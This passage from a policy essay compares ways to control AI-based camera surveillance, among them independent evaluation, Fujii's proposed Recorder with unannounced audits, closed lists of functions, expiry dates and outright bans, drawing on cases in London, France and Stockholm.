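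The evaluator has to be independent, and its findings need to have consequences. Berlin's police plan to evaluate their own system. France appointed a separate committee that was willing to publish embarrassing results but could only advise. If French law had ended each function that missed its pass mark, ministers who wanted to keep one would have had to ask parliament to restore it. Parliament could still have restored it or lowered the mark, but it would have had to explain why.

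### Unannounced audits

In *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, Zorz (2026) describes a system of checks that Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. An independent body called the Recorder would control a digital barrier around the analysis software. Before releasing any result, the operator would have to declare which cameras and period it covered and what it was for. The Recorder would check this declaration against the legal rules and log its decision in a record that is difficult to alter.

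The Recorder could not see the footage or the results, so it would not become another organisation watching the public, but it also could not tell whether the operator was lying. Fujii gives the example of an operator that says it is looking for a missing child and then uses the footage for something else. To catch such misuse, auditors would arrive unannounced and compare the declaration with what the operator had released. Those responsible could face fines, prosecution and public exposure.

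Fujii says the expected penalty for misuse should exceed the expected benefit. If an unauthorised search for fare evaders brought in £50,000 and audits caught one in 20 such searches, the penalty would have to be more than £1 million. A fine of that size might not deter a public railway's managers, because passengers or taxpayers would end up paying it. Penalties on the managers themselves would probably work better.

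Zorz sets out other weaknesses in the proposal. An operator that got round the barrier would leave no entry in the record. The Recorder could become too close to the organisations it supervises. It would also enforce the rules even if they were unfair.

For this last reason, audits would have had limited effect in London and France. TfL's managers approved the second phase and staff updated the documents, so an auditor would have found that the use matched its declaration. Audits would have helped only if somebody outside TfL had limited the fare evasion alerts to statistics. In France, the Recorder would have followed the wider law as soon as it came into force. Audits are better suited to detecting hidden misuse, such as when somebody in a French police investigation used BriefCam's facial recognition despite being told it was illegal.

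There is little evidence yet about how well the idea works in practice. In an earlier experiment, Fujii mounted 11 cameras on streetlights and told the 2,218 nearby households about them. Residents' opinions were favourable, but Fujii did not check whether anyone had changed their behaviour. Fujii now says that approval should count only if people also keep using the same routes and taking part in public life as before. This standard is demanding, and better than the opinion polls that operators usually cite.

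Opponents may also worry that strong safeguards will be used to justify far more surveillance. *Smartphone-Based Sensing Network for Emergency Detection* (2026), a concept paper from Gunma University, applies the same system of records to phones that would listen for signs of serious crime. Each phone would analyse speech itself and delete anything that was not urgent. But the software would be compulsory, and owners could stop it only by switching off the phone. The paper identifies misuse by authorised insiders as its central problem and acknowledges that an update could secretly add new functions. Many people would reasonably refuse such a phone even if the audits worked perfectly.

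### Prohibition and the cost of delay

The simplest control is to ban the software, as some French deputies proposed. A ban would have prevented both TfL's second phase and the expansion in France. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule about purposes, because an inspector would only have to find the software. But it would remove alarms for people on the tracks, so a ban is more convincing for uses that need to identify people or judge their behaviour than for an alarm based on where somebody is standing.

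The table compares the controls on the assumption that they had been in place before each system expanded.

| Control | Could the operator undo it alone? | London's second phase | France's new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face blurring | Yes | No effect, since TfL removed it | No effect |
| Totals only, with pictures deleted in the camera | Yes, unless somebody else controls updates | Would have made it much harder | Unsuitable for alerts |
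| Privid | Yes, if it owns the video | Would have prevented it if another body held the video | Unsuitable for alerts |
| Closed list of functions and outputs | Not if the list is in law | Would probably have prevented it | Little effect unless the list also named places |
| New York's ban on biometrics for fares | No | No effect | No effect |
| Vote by elected representatives | No | Would have made it public earlier and might have stopped it | Parliament did vote |
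| Public register, updated in advance | Perhaps, by leaving out a change | Would have made it public earlier | Little effect |
| Expiry date with pass marks | No | Might have ended it | Might have ended some functions |
| Unannounced audits | No | Effective only with stricter outside rules | No effect |
| Prohibition | No | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it, unless repealed |

The controls that would have worked in London all depend on someone outside TfL being able to refuse a change. The technical measures are useful mainly because they make it harder to change a system without others knowing. If TfL had needed new cameras or another organisation's digital key, more people would have known about the second phase before it began. In France the expansion was already public, so only a stricter rule or a different vote would have stopped it.

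Operators can fairly object that outside approval delays systems that might save lives. If Stockholm's track alarms reduced suicides and attempts by 59%, the lower of the two estimates, a six-month delay at those 14 stations would have led to one or two more suicides or attempts. That estimate is very uncertain, but it is a good reason not to require a long political process for every track alarm.

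Approval could instead depend on how much a change would reveal about people. A regulator could authorise a standard track alarm in advance, so that any station meeting the conditions could install it at once. Staff could correct a badly drawn zone or switch off a faulty camera without approval. They would need a new public decision before storing faces, linking one person's journeys or sending the alerts to the police.
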